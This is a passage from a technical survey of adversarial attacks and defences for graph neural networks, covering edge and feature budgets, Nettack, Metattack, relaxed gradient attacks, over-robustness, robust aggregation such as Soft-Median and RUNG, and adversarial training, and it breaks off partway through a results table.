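where $A$ and $X$ hold the original edges and features, and $A'$ and $X'$ the altered ones. If the features record which words a paper contains, adding a word costs as much as adding an edge. Node injection needs its own limits, on the number of new nodes and on the edges each may have.

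A local attack aims to change the predicted label of one chosen node, while a global attack aims to lower accuracy on the whole test set. Local budgets are usually a fixed number of changes or a multiple of the target's degree (its number of neighbours), and global budgets are usually a share of all edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the local budget at the target's degree and the global budget at up to 5% of all edges. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Cora with 5,278 edges. A 5% budget there allows 263 changes, which the attacker can place anywhere. Most nodes in Cora have only a few edges, so that is enough to replace all the neighbours of dozens of nodes.

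### How many edges change a prediction

Suppose a layer replaces each node's value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values, and that a node and its two neighbours all have the value +1. If the attacker adds $k$ neighbours with the value −1, the average becomes $(3-k)/(3+k)$, which is zero at three added neighbours and negative at four. If the node had 20 neighbours, all at +1 like the node itself, the attacker would need to add 22 to make its average negative. Deleting a real neighbour lowers the sum by as much as adding a false one, so a mixture of the two takes just as many changes.

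The type of budget therefore determines which nodes look robust. With five changes, the attacker can flip the node with two neighbours but not the one with 20. If the budget equals the target's number of neighbours, the attacker can flip neither node, but allowing two more changes for each target is enough to flip both.

Injected nodes can do the job with fewer edges in a GCN, which weights each neighbour by $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$ and so gives more influence to neighbours with few links. Suppose the target's two real neighbours have nine links each, counting the link to themselves. The attacker injects two nodes with the value −1 that link only to the target and themselves. The target now has five links, and the layer outputs

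$$\frac15+\frac{2}{\sqrt{5\cdot 9}}-\frac{2}{\sqrt{5\cdot 2}}\approx-0.13.$$

Two injected nodes are enough here, compared with four under plain averaging. If the attacker can also choose extreme features for the injected nodes, one may be enough.

An injection attack can also learn where to put its edges. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes NIPA, a poisoning attack that first adds isolated nodes to the graph. It then repeatedly links an injected node to another node and gives the injected node a false label, which the model learns from during training. NIPA uses reinforcement learning to choose the links and labels that reduce the trained model's accuracy.

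### Nettack and Metattack

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a local attack on edges and features. It works on a substitute model. This model is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, so its scores are $\hat A^2XW$, where $\hat A$ is the GCN's normalised edge matrix and $W$ combines the weights of both layers.

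1. Train the substitute on the known labels.
2. List the edge and feature changes that keep the graph's statistics close to the original.
3. For each change, compute the target's score for the strongest wrong class minus its score for the correct class.
4. Make the change that raises this difference most. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The substitute makes step 3 fast because changing one edge affects only a few entries of $\hat A^2$, and Nettack can update those without recomputing the rest. Zügner and colleagues found that the changes Nettack chose also fooled other models.

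According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), Nettack preserves statistics including the distribution of node degrees and which features occur together. Preserving these is meant to keep the attack unnoticeable, but preserving degrees is a weak restriction. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker could repeatedly swap the endpoints of two random edges until the whole graph was rewired, and every node would still have its original degree.

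Metattack is a global poisoning attack, so it has to predict how each edge will affect a model that has yet to be trained. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat the graph $G$ as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training. They train a substitute for $T$ steps of gradient descent,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(G)),$$

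and then differentiate the attacker's loss back through all $T$ steps. The result, the meta-gradient, estimates how a small change to each edge entry $a_{uv}$ would affect the loss after training. *DeepInsight* (2021) gives the rule for choosing an edge, which is to flip the pair with the largest value of

$$\nabla^{\text{meta}}_{a_{uv}}\,(1-2a_{uv}).$$

The second factor is +1 for a missing edge, which the attacker can only add, and −1 for an existing edge, which the attacker can only delete. A missing edge with a meta-gradient of +0.4 scores 0.4 and an existing edge with −0.7 scores 0.7, so Metattack deletes the existing edge. It then retrains the substitute on the changed graph and repeats.

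The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that changing 5% of the edges of CiteSeer, another citation network, raised the misclassification rate above 30%. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate before the attack. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani trained an undefended GCN on one common split of CiteSeer, and it misclassified 30.1% of test papers without any attack. Error rates vary with the split, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the damage from the attack.

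Nettack and Metattack are greedy, meaning they make the best single change at each step and never undo it. One long run therefore also produces an attack for every smaller budget, but Mujkanovic and colleagues find greedy attacks relatively weak.

### Gradient attacks on a relaxed graph

PGD needs values it can change gradually. On graphs, the attacker gets them by giving every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped.

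1. Set all the probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises it.
3. Project the probabilities so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum, the expected number of flips, is within the budget. Return to step 2.
4. After the last step, draw several graphs from the probabilities and keep the most damaging one that respects the budget.

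Suppose the budget is two flips and five pairs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 2.8. The projection subtracts 0.175 from each and raises negative results to zero, leaving 0.725, 0.625, 0.425, 0.225 and 0, which sum to 2.

The method has two main weaknesses. During the search, the model receives a graph with fractional edges, and it may respond differently to the whole edges in the final graph. The attack also has to store a probability for every pair of nodes. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, but OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, has 14.3 billion.

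PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), by Geisler and colleagues, reduces the storage by working on a random block of node pairs. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs whose probability is not negligible and replaces the rest with newly drawn ones. Towards the end it stops drawing new pairs, refines the probabilities in the final block and samples a graph from them as PGD does. For OGB-arXiv, a block of a million pairs would need less than a ten-thousandth of the storage needed for all pairs, but the search might never draw some of the best ones.

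The attacker's choice of loss also affects the result. In a global attack, cross-entropy keeps rising as the prediction for a misclassified node gets worse, so the attack can waste edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified. Mujkanovic and colleagues often use the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival instead. It is steepest near the decision boundary and levels off on both sides, which directs the budget to nodes whose predicted labels a few edge changes could flip.

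No single attack was best on every graph in Ngo and colleagues' tests. By changing one edge, Nettack made an undefended GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets on Cora, all of which the GCN had classified correctly before the attack. On Squirrel, a graph with low homophily, Nettack succeeded on only 1.9% of targets, while FGA, which flips the edges with the strongest gradients, succeeded on 62.4%. On OGB-arXiv, only three of the seven attacks could be evaluated within 120 hours of computing. With five edge changes, SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target, succeeded on 58.7% of the GCN's targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD computed on a substitute model and 36.7% for a baseline that uses no gradients.

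### High-degree nodes as targets and carriers

Ngo and colleagues also found that, across four undefended models and three homophilous graphs, their poisoning attacks succeeded on only 5–28% of the highest-degree targets. Nodes with few neighbours or small margins were much more vulnerable. This fits the averaging example, since the benchmark allowed one to five changes regardless of the target's degree.

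Many earlier evaluations chose targets as Nettack did, taking the ten nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and twenty at random. Because most nodes have few neighbours, this selection includes few high-degree nodes and can make GNNs seem more fragile than they would be on denser networks. However, a high degree would protect a node less if the attacker's budget grew in proportion to it.

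A theorem by Mafi and colleagues seems at first to contradict these results, because it gives high-degree nodes the largest changes. It concerns attacks on features. As in Nettack, the model is a GCN without the nonlinear function, here with $L$ layers. The attacker can change every node's features and looks for the change $\Delta X$ that moves the model's outputs most:

$$\max_{\Delta X}\;\|\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma.$$

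The constraint limits the sum of the squared changes, and the objective is the square of the output change's largest singular value. The best attack is

$$\Delta X^\star=\sqrt\gamma\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|_2}\;w_1^\top.$$

Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle because the two factors can be computed independently. The vector $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that the model's weights amplify most, and it does not depend on the graph. The other factor, which does not depend on the weights, makes the size of each node's change proportional to the square root of $d_i$, its number of links including one to itself. A node with 20 neighbours has 21 links and a node with two has three, so the first receives a change $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ times as large.

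The square root comes from the GCN's own averaging. If every node $j$ starts with the value $\sqrt{d_j}$, one layer gives node $i$

$$\sum_j\frac{\sqrt{d_j}}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}=\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}=\sqrt{d_i},$$

where the sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours. The pattern passes through any number of layers unchanged, while on a connected graph every pattern at right angles to it shrinks.

Attackers can use a high-degree node to change its neighbours' predictions even when its own prediction is hard to change. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, each of which has one other neighbour, and all the values are +1. The model averages each node's value with its neighbours' values and predicts the sign of the result. If an attacker lowers the hub's value to −3, the hub's average falls only to $(20-3)/21\approx+0.81$, so its prediction stays the same. Each neighbour's average falls to $(1+1-3)/3\approx-0.33$,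 which flips all 20 of their predictions.

The theorem also measures how far the outputs move, not how many predictions change. Under the optimal attack, the outputs of high-degree nodes move the most. But a GCN also tends to give these nodes larger scores before the attack, because the contributions of many agreeing neighbours add up in the same way. For an attack on a single target, Mafi and colleagues derive a different allocation, in which each node's change is proportional to its influence on that target.

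The attack is optimal only for the simplified model. On a real GCN trained on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, it lowered accuracy by 57.4 points, while PGD lowered it by 76.2. In the targeted tests, it did better than Nettack and took about 5 milliseconds per target, compared with Nettack's 352. With five feature changes on Cora, it fooled 23.0% of targets and Nettack fooled 19.5%. Both figures are below the 29.6% that Nettack achieved with a single edge in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. The two studies chose their targets differently, but an edge can plausibly do more damage than a feature change because it brings in all of another node's features.

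### Do the edges help or harm?

An MLP is immune to edge attacks, but its clean accuracy on Cora was 26 points below the GCN's. Which model is the better choice depends on how informative the node features are and how many edges the attacker can change.

Gosch and colleagues' synthetic graphs make it possible to estimate the trade-off. Each training graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. A typical node therefore has about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other, as in Cora. The classes' average features lie $K$ standard deviations apart. Because Gosch and colleagues know how the graphs are generated, they can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more likely class and has the highest possible expected accuracy on clean graphs.

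| $K$ | Features only | Features and edges | One false edge per node | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 90% | 80% | 62% | 42% |
| 1 | 68% | 92% | 83% | 68% | 49% |
| 2 | 83% | 95% | 91% | 81% | 67% |
| 3 | 93% | 97% | 96% | 91% | 83% |

The last three columns are rough estimates for the classifier that uses edges. Each is the classifier's clean accuracy times the share of nodes whose likelier class stayed the same when Gosch and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class. This share is assumed to be the same among correctly classified nodes, and a node's original class counts as the right answer.

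With one false edge per node, the edges still help the classifier at every $K$ in the table. Two false edges remove most or all of the benefit, and with three the classifier would do better without the graph. This holds even for the classifier that is optimal on clean graphs, so the weakness does not come from poor training.

However, an attacker can rarely change three edges for every node. On Cora, a global budget of 263 changes would cover about 88 of the 2,708 papers, or 3%, at three edges each. Attacking that share of nodes at $K=1$ would lower average accuracy only from 92% to about 90%, still far above the 68% from features alone. Relational data can therefore improve average accuracy considerably while making a few chosen nodes much easier to attack. Those few nodes may be the ones that matter in a system meant to catch people who want to avoid detection.

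### When rewiring changes the right answer

An adversarial change to an input is supposed to leave its correct label unchanged. People can check this for an image by looking at it, but a graph is hard to inspect, and replacing all of a node's neighbours may change the node's correct label.

In the synthetic graphs, an edge is $0.63/0.15=4.2$ times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes. For a node with three neighbours in class A and one in class B, the edges favour class A by $4.2^2\approx18$ to 1, ignoring the slight evidence from missing edges. At $K=1$, typical features for class A raise that to about 29 to 1. Each added neighbour from class B divides the odds by 4.2. After three, the odds are about 0.4 to 1, so class B is more likely, and a classifier that still predicts A fails to use good evidence.

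Gosch and colleagues found that such reversals are common within ordinary budgets. At $K=1$, the more likely class changed for 9.1% of nodes with a budget of one added edge, 46.8% with three, and 99.4% with the node's degree plus two. At $K=3$, where the features are more informative, the corresponding figures were 1.9%, 14.3% and 51.7%.

They therefore compare each model with a reference classifier, the Bayes-optimal one in these experiments. Suppose the two agree on the clean graph. A changed graph is adversarial if only the model's answer changes, and the model is over-robust if only the reference answer changes.

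Whether this is the right test depends on what the edges mean. The Bayes-optimal classifier computes which class is more likely, assuming that the changed graph arose by the same process as the original. That assumption is false when an attacker changed the edges. Adding false citations to a biology paper does not make it a machine-learning paper, so its correct label is still "biology". In other cases the links partly determine the label. If a social-media account drops its friends and starts to interact only with a spam network, "spammer" may well be the correct label. A limit on the number of changed edges cannot by itself distinguish these cases.

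### Models that resist changes they should respond to

A classifier that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, because its answers never change. It would get a perfect score on ordinary robustness measures, but it is over-robust because it keeps its answer even when the right answer changes. To separate robustness from over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a model withstands before its answer flips, then subtract those it withstands once the reference answer has changed. If a model withstands five changes to a node whose more likely class switches at the fourth, the last two changes count as over-robustness, which is 40% of the total.

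All the GNNs tested were over-robust. One deliberately weak attack linked the target node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. With a budget equal to the target's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to this attack at $K=0.5$ was over-robustness. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. An MLP ignores edges, so its over-robustness is an upper bound for attacks that do not depend on the model. The GNNs came close to this bound under the weak attack.

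One remedy is label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges so that predictions depend more on the neighbours' actual classes. Applying it to the GCN's outputs lowered the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of test accuracy. This could help against someone who takes over a trusted account and uses it maliciously, since an over-robust model may still classify the account as trustworthy after its links have changed.

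Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict under their definitions. The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible expected error, and when it is also the reference classifier, it has no adversarial or over-robust examples by definition. The proof covers classifying one newly added node and assumes that the set of available models includes the Bayes-optimal classifier, which practical GNNs may be unable to represent.

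The evidence from real graphs is less direct, because nobody knows the process that generated them. On Cora-ML, half of the papers with a single neighbour kept their predicted label through more than ten edge changes from a weak attack. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they could not confirm this without a reference classifier. Under strong attacks on the synthetic graphs, correcting for over-robustness did not change which models ranked as most robust, so uncorrected robustness scores can still be useful for comparing defences.

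### Which changes are feasible

Edge budgets usually count every edge change equally, but a real attacker can change only some edges. In fraud detection, which Bahi lists among the uses of GNNs, a fraudster could add nodes and edges to a payment network by opening accounts and sending money to honest users. Deleting past payments would require breaking into the bank's records. The fraudster also cannot easily make honest customers send money back, so a model that uses the direction of payments gives the attacker fewer options than one that ignores direction.

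*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on citation networks in which a large language model changes a paper's title and two of its edges, without access to the target classifier. The language model deletes the edge to the neighbour it selects as most relevant, adds an edge to an unrelated paper, and works a keyword from that paper into the title. Chen and colleagues report performance drops of up to 76.3%.

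An author could carry out part of this attack, since authors choose their own titles and references. But an edge may also represent a citation from someone else's paper, which the author cannot delete. Changed labels are again a problem, because the prompt asks for a title that fits the other paper's category. A classifier that switches to that category may be responding correctly to the new title.

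Injected text also has to pass as real writing. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which WTGIA, an attack that injects nodes with text, became less effective as the text became easier to read. An attacker who can set a node's features to any numbers avoids this trade-off, but on a real platform the features usually come from text or behaviour that other people can inspect.

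## Robust averaging, adversarial training and text features on graphs

A defender can make a GNN harder to fool by changing how it averages over neighbours, how it trains, or which features describe each node. Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of many earlier graph defences below that of an MLP, which ignores edges, so newer defences need to be tested against the same kind of attack.

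### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of the values that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, one value is enough however many others there are, so the breakdown point is effectively zero. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

Suppose a node has three neighbours with the value +1, and an attacker adds one with the value −10. The mean drops to −1.75, but the median stays at +1. If the attacker instead adds four such neighbours, they outnumber the real ones, and the mean drops to −5.3 and the median to −10.

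The median protects against extreme values but not against a majority of false neighbours. If every value had to be +1 or −1, the median would be no safer than the mean, because both turn negative once false neighbours outnumber real ones. Many nodes have only one or two neighbours, so an attacker needs very few edges to make half of a node's neighbours false.

### Soft-Median

Soft-Median, a defence by Geisler and colleagues, replaces the GCN's average with an approximate median. Finding an exact median means ranking the values, which does not suit gradient training, so the method takes a weighted mean that favours neighbours close to the median. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, give its output for node $i$ as

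$$\tilde m_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=e^{-\beta\|f_j-m_i\|_2},$$

where $f_j$ is the feature vector of neighbour $j$, $m_i$ is the exact median of each feature, and $\beta$ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. In the example with one false neighbour, $\beta=1$ gives the −10 a weight of about 0.00002, and the output stays at +1.00. With $\beta=0.1$ the weight is 0.33 and the output is −0.10, so a small $\beta$ loses the protection.

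Hou and colleagues attacked Soft-Median and other defences by running PGD directly on each defended model and changing edges after training. RUNG is their own defence. The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML when the attacker targets one node at a time, with a budget set as a share of that node's degree.

| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
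| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Soft-Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| RUNG, absolute distances | 84.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

Soft-Median is far more accurate than the GCN up to a budget of 100%, but it only matches the MLP at 20% and falls behind it after that. Its accuracy collapses about where the breakdown point predicts. At 100%, the attacker can add as many false neighbours as the node has real ones. At 150%, false neighbours can outnumber real ones by three to two, and accuracy drops from 46.7% to 8.0%. Many of these figures vary by 5 to 10 points between random splits, so only the large differences mean much.

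Global attacks did less damage. With 5% of edges changed, Soft-Median kept 78.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the GCN and 65.0% for the MLP. It fell below the MLP only when the attacker could change 30% of the edges.

### Why the median drifts

Soft-Median lost accuracy even at budgets too small for false neighbours to form a majority. Hou and colleagues attribute this to estimation bias. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the values, so distant values pull it harder than near ones. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, so all values pull it equally hard regardless of distance. One false value moves the median only a little, but the effects of several false values add up.

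Suppose a node's real neighbours have the values 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and every false neighbour has the value −10. The last column uses the penalty from RUNG, with a threshold of 3.

| False neighbours | Mean | Median | RUNG's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −2.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −3.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The drift here is too small to change the sign, but it could change the label of a node near the decision boundary. A network also repeats the averaging in every layer. Hou and colleagues show that two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, also penalise something close to absolute distances, although their layers look different. That would explain why all three performed similarly under attack.

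### RUNG

RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation) uses a penalty that stops growing once two nodes are far enough apart:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y<\gamma\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

A neighbour at distance $y$ pulls with strength $1-y/\gamma$, which reaches zero at the threshold $\gamma$. Statisticians know this as the minimax concave penalty and use it to avoid the same bias in regression. RUNG looks for the node vectors $f_i$ that minimise

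$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma\!\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|_2\right)+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|_2^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $f_i^{(0)}$ is the vector that an MLP computes from the node's own features. The algorithm is a form of iteratively reweighted least squares.

1. Start every node at $f_i^{(0)}$.
2. For each edge, compute the distance $y_{ij}$ inside the penalty and set the weight $W_{ij}=\max(0,\,1/y_{ij}-1/\gamma)$. With $\gamma=3$, a distance of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.67, a distance of 2 gives 0.17, and any distance of 3 or more gives zero.
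3. Replace each node's vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors and its own starting vector:

$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\,f_j/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i+\lambda}.$$

4. Return to step 2.

Each pass is one layer of the network, and Hou and colleagues use ten layers. Plain gradient descent would need a step size that suits the graph and the current weights. Here the denominator in step 3 sets the step size automatically, and Hou and colleagues prove that no pass makes the objective worse.

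The new penalty alone does not raise the breakdown point. A fifth false neighbour in the example would bring the false share to one half, and the value with the lowest total penalty would then be −10. RUNG withstands larger attacks because of the second term, which ties each node to its own features. Suppose the node starts at +1, $\lambda$ is 0.25, and there are ten false neighbours. If we ignore degrees and hold the neighbours fixed, a version with absolute distances ends at −9, because the combined pull of the false neighbours outweighs the tie to the node's own features. RUNG stays at +1.0, because neighbours that far away exert no pull.

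The attack results show the same contrast. At a budget of 200%, RUNG kept 69.3% accuracy, compared with 14.0% for the version that uses absolute distances, so nearly all of the improvement at large budgets comes from the penalty. RUNG is still no better than the MLP at budgets of 50% and above. When most of a node's edges look wrong, RUNG relies on the node's own features, which are all an MLP uses. But on a clean graph, RUNG classifies 84.0% of the same nodes correctly, compared with the MLP's 72.6%.

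RUNG may mask gradients, since an edge with zero weight also has a zero gradient. Accuracy did not fall between budgets of 150% and 200%, and Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget that does no extra damage as a warning sign of masking. But the fallback to node features could also explain that result. Hou and colleagues also transferred attacks from every other network they tested, and all of these did less damage than the direct attack, whereas masking usually produces the reverse. The direct attack adapted to the defence by adding edges between nodes with similar features, which RUNG does not prune.

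Under a global attack on 5% of edges, RUNG and Soft-Median scored practically the same, 78.9% and 78.6%. At 40%, RUNG scored 65.1%, Soft-Median 58.1% and the MLP 65.0%. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG's advantage appears mainly at large budgets. At those budgets, rewiring may also change a node's correct label, so some of RUNG's robustness there could be over-robustness.

### Why visible test nodes mislead

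Adversarial training is the most dependable defence for images, but it took longer to show convincing results on graphs. Part of the difficulty is that, in the usual test, the test nodes are already in the graph during training and the attacker changes edges afterwards. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that perfect robustness is then trivial, because the defender can store the clean graph and classify it instead of the changed one. No attack can alter a prediction and clean accuracy stays the same, but the model also ignores every genuine change to the graph.

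A trained network can learn something similar by accident. Earlier work on graphs combined adversarial training with self-training, in which an ordinary model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and the final model trains on those predictions as well. The predictions come from the clean graph, so the final model learns what that graph implied about each test node.

Gosch and colleagues found that, on Cora with PGD changing 10% of edges, most of the robustness previously credited to adversarial training came from self-training. Without self-training, adversarial training could even make a GCN less robust. When they trained a more flexible network against a very strong attacker, the network's accuracy hardly fell at any attack budget because it had memorised a predicted label for each node's features and did not use the edges.

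They correct this by leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and adding them only for evaluation. Self-training then does no harm, because the model makes no predictions about test nodes during training.

### Flexible message passing and limits per node

A GCN combines neighbours by a fixed rule, so adversarial training cannot teach it to rely on them less. Gosch and colleagues therefore used networks that learn the rule, mainly GPRGNN, which computes

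$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}c_k\,\hat A^kH\right).$$

Here $H$ holds the outputs of an MLP on each node's own features, $\hat A$ is the GCN's normalised edge matrix, and the learned coefficient $c_k$ is the weight given to information from $k$ steps away. Suppose a node's own value is +1 and an attack has pushed the value from its neighbours to −0.5. With $c_0=0.2$ and $c_1=0.8$, the output is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. With both coefficients at 0.5, it is +0.25. Training on attacked graphs can similarly shift the coefficients to give more weight to the node's own value.

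It can also move them too far. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore nearly all the edges when the training attack had only a global budget, because such an attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues therefore added a limit for each node. Their attack, LR-BCD, follows PR-BCD but considers the candidate changes in order of value and accepts one only if it stays within the global budget and both nodes' budgets. With these limits in training, GPRGNN kept using the edges.

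Each node's budget is half its degree, rounded down, so a node with one neighbour allows no change and a node with two allows one. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, so LR-BCD is a much weaker attack on any single node than Hou and colleagues' local attack.

The table gives accuracy on CiteSeer. Budgets are a share of the test nodes' edges, counted as half the sum of their degrees. Adversarial training used a 20% budget. "Limited" means LR-BCD and "unlimited" means PR-BCD.

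| Model | Clean | 10%, limited | 10%, unlimited | 25%, limited | 25%, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN, trained on unlimited attacks | 72.0% | 61.6% | 57.0% | 53.9% | 43.8% |
| Soft-Median | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 58.9% | 55.3% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, trained on limited attacks | 73.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
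| GPRGNN, trained on unlimited attacks | 72.6% | 69.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Under the strongest attack in the table, adversarial training added 5.8 points to the GCN and 18.4 to GPRGNN, so GPRGNN's flexible architecture matters a great deal. Adversarial training on graphs lowers clean accuracy only slightly, unlike adversarial training on images. The gain also depends on the data. Under the same attack, it was 22 points on Cora-ML but only 4 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles with more mixed neighbourhoods.

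All of these attacks target the defended model directly, but training used the same family of attacks as the test, so another kind of attack might do more damage. Certificates do not depend on the choice of attack. Gosch and colleagues used randomised smoothing with random edge changes to certify correct predictions against up to three added edges. They certified 1.7% of nodes with an ordinary GCN, 62.0% with Soft-Median, 44.1% with GPRGNN without adversarial training, and about 70% with adversarially trained GPRGNN.

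Two teams have now found that Soft-Median keeps its advantage over an undefended GCN under adaptive attacks. Gosch's team includes some of Soft-Median's designers, but Hou and colleagues were arguing for a competing method and had no reason to favor Soft-Median. The gains for RUNG and adversarially trained GPRGNN are larger but less well tested, because their adaptive results come from the teams that proposed them.

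### Bounds on feature attacks

A network can reduce the damage from attacks on node features by limiting how much its layers amplify a change. The norm $\|W\|$ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The norms of successive layers multiply, so two layers with norms of 3 and 2 could enlarge a change sixfold. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) presents GCORN, a GCN whose training constrains the weight matrices to be orthonormal, which keeps each norm at 1.

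Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, prove a related bound for networks that classify whole graphs. If a GCN with $L$ layers averages the vectors of its $n$ nodes, the expected change in its output is at most

$$\frac1n\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|\right)\left(\sum_u\hat w_u\right)\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to the features and $\hat w_u$ adds up the weighted paths of $L-1$ steps from node $u$. If the network sums the vectors instead, the factor $1/n$ disappears. For a molecule with 30 atoms, the bound is then 30 times as large.

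A smaller bound does not always mean a more robust classifier. Summing 30 vectors makes the output 30 times as large as averaging them, so the gaps between class scores can grow as much as the bound does. Mafi and colleagues raise the same objection to simply shrinking the weights, because this reduces the effect of an attack and the margin it has to overcome by the same factor. Besides shrinking the output, orthonormal weights leave no especially sensitive direction for an attacker to exploit in a GCN without the nonlinear function.

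The theory behind GCORN also concerns expected robustness, which is an average over the permitted changes, while an attacker looks for the worst one. The worst case can be much worse than the average. For example, the best attack on the linear cat-or-dog classifier moved its score dozens of times as far as a typical random change did. Ennadir and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that the average still gives some insight into the worst case.

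### Separation-based training

SepAT, a training method that Mafi and colleagues derive from their separation theorem, trains against a specific bad direction. The theorem supplies that direction, the feature change $\Delta X^\star$, without any search. SepAT adds this penalty for each labelled node $u$:

$$\sum_{s\in\{+1,-1\}}\left\|f_\theta(A,X+s\,\Delta X^\star)_u-f_\theta(A,X)_u\right\|_2^2.$$

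It trains the network to give nearly the same output when the features move either way along that direction. Both signs are necessary because a real GCN is nonlinear and responds to them differently. Recomputing $\Delta X^\star$ takes very little time compared with the rest of a training step, whereas adversarial training with $k$ steps of PGD takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training.

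The table compares a standard GCN with one trained by SepAT. The attack is the one from the theorem, using the more damaging sign and a budget of $\|\Delta X\|_F=10$.

| Dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, standard | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

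SepAT helps on Cora and CiteSeer, where each feature records whether a word is present. On PubMed, where the features are continuous word weights, it gains 2.0 points under attack but loses 2.2 on clean data. Mafi and colleagues explain this with an ablation in which the feature direction that SepAT controls accounted for only about a quarter of the attack's damage on continuous data.

These results cover only the attack that SepAT trains against. Mafi and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks in other directions. Such attacks might well give lower figures, since PGD damaged their undefended GCN on Cora-ML more than the theorem's attack did.

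### Text features from language models

A GNN can fall back on a node's own features only if they are informative. Most experiments on citation networks describe a paper by simple word statistics, but a language model can encode its text in much more detail. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested whether these more detailed features make GNNs harder to poison. They combined eight text encoders with three GNNs and compared the resulting 24 models with the same GNNs on older word-based features. Six attacks changed edges before training and three changed text.

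The table gives a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of edges. The language-model columns give results for the encoder that did best under attack, which was E5-Large on Cora and TAPE on the other datasets. TAPE adds explanations written by GPT-3.5 to the text.

| Dataset | Older features, clean | Older features, attacked | Language model, clean | Language model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
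| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 84.4% | 80.6% |
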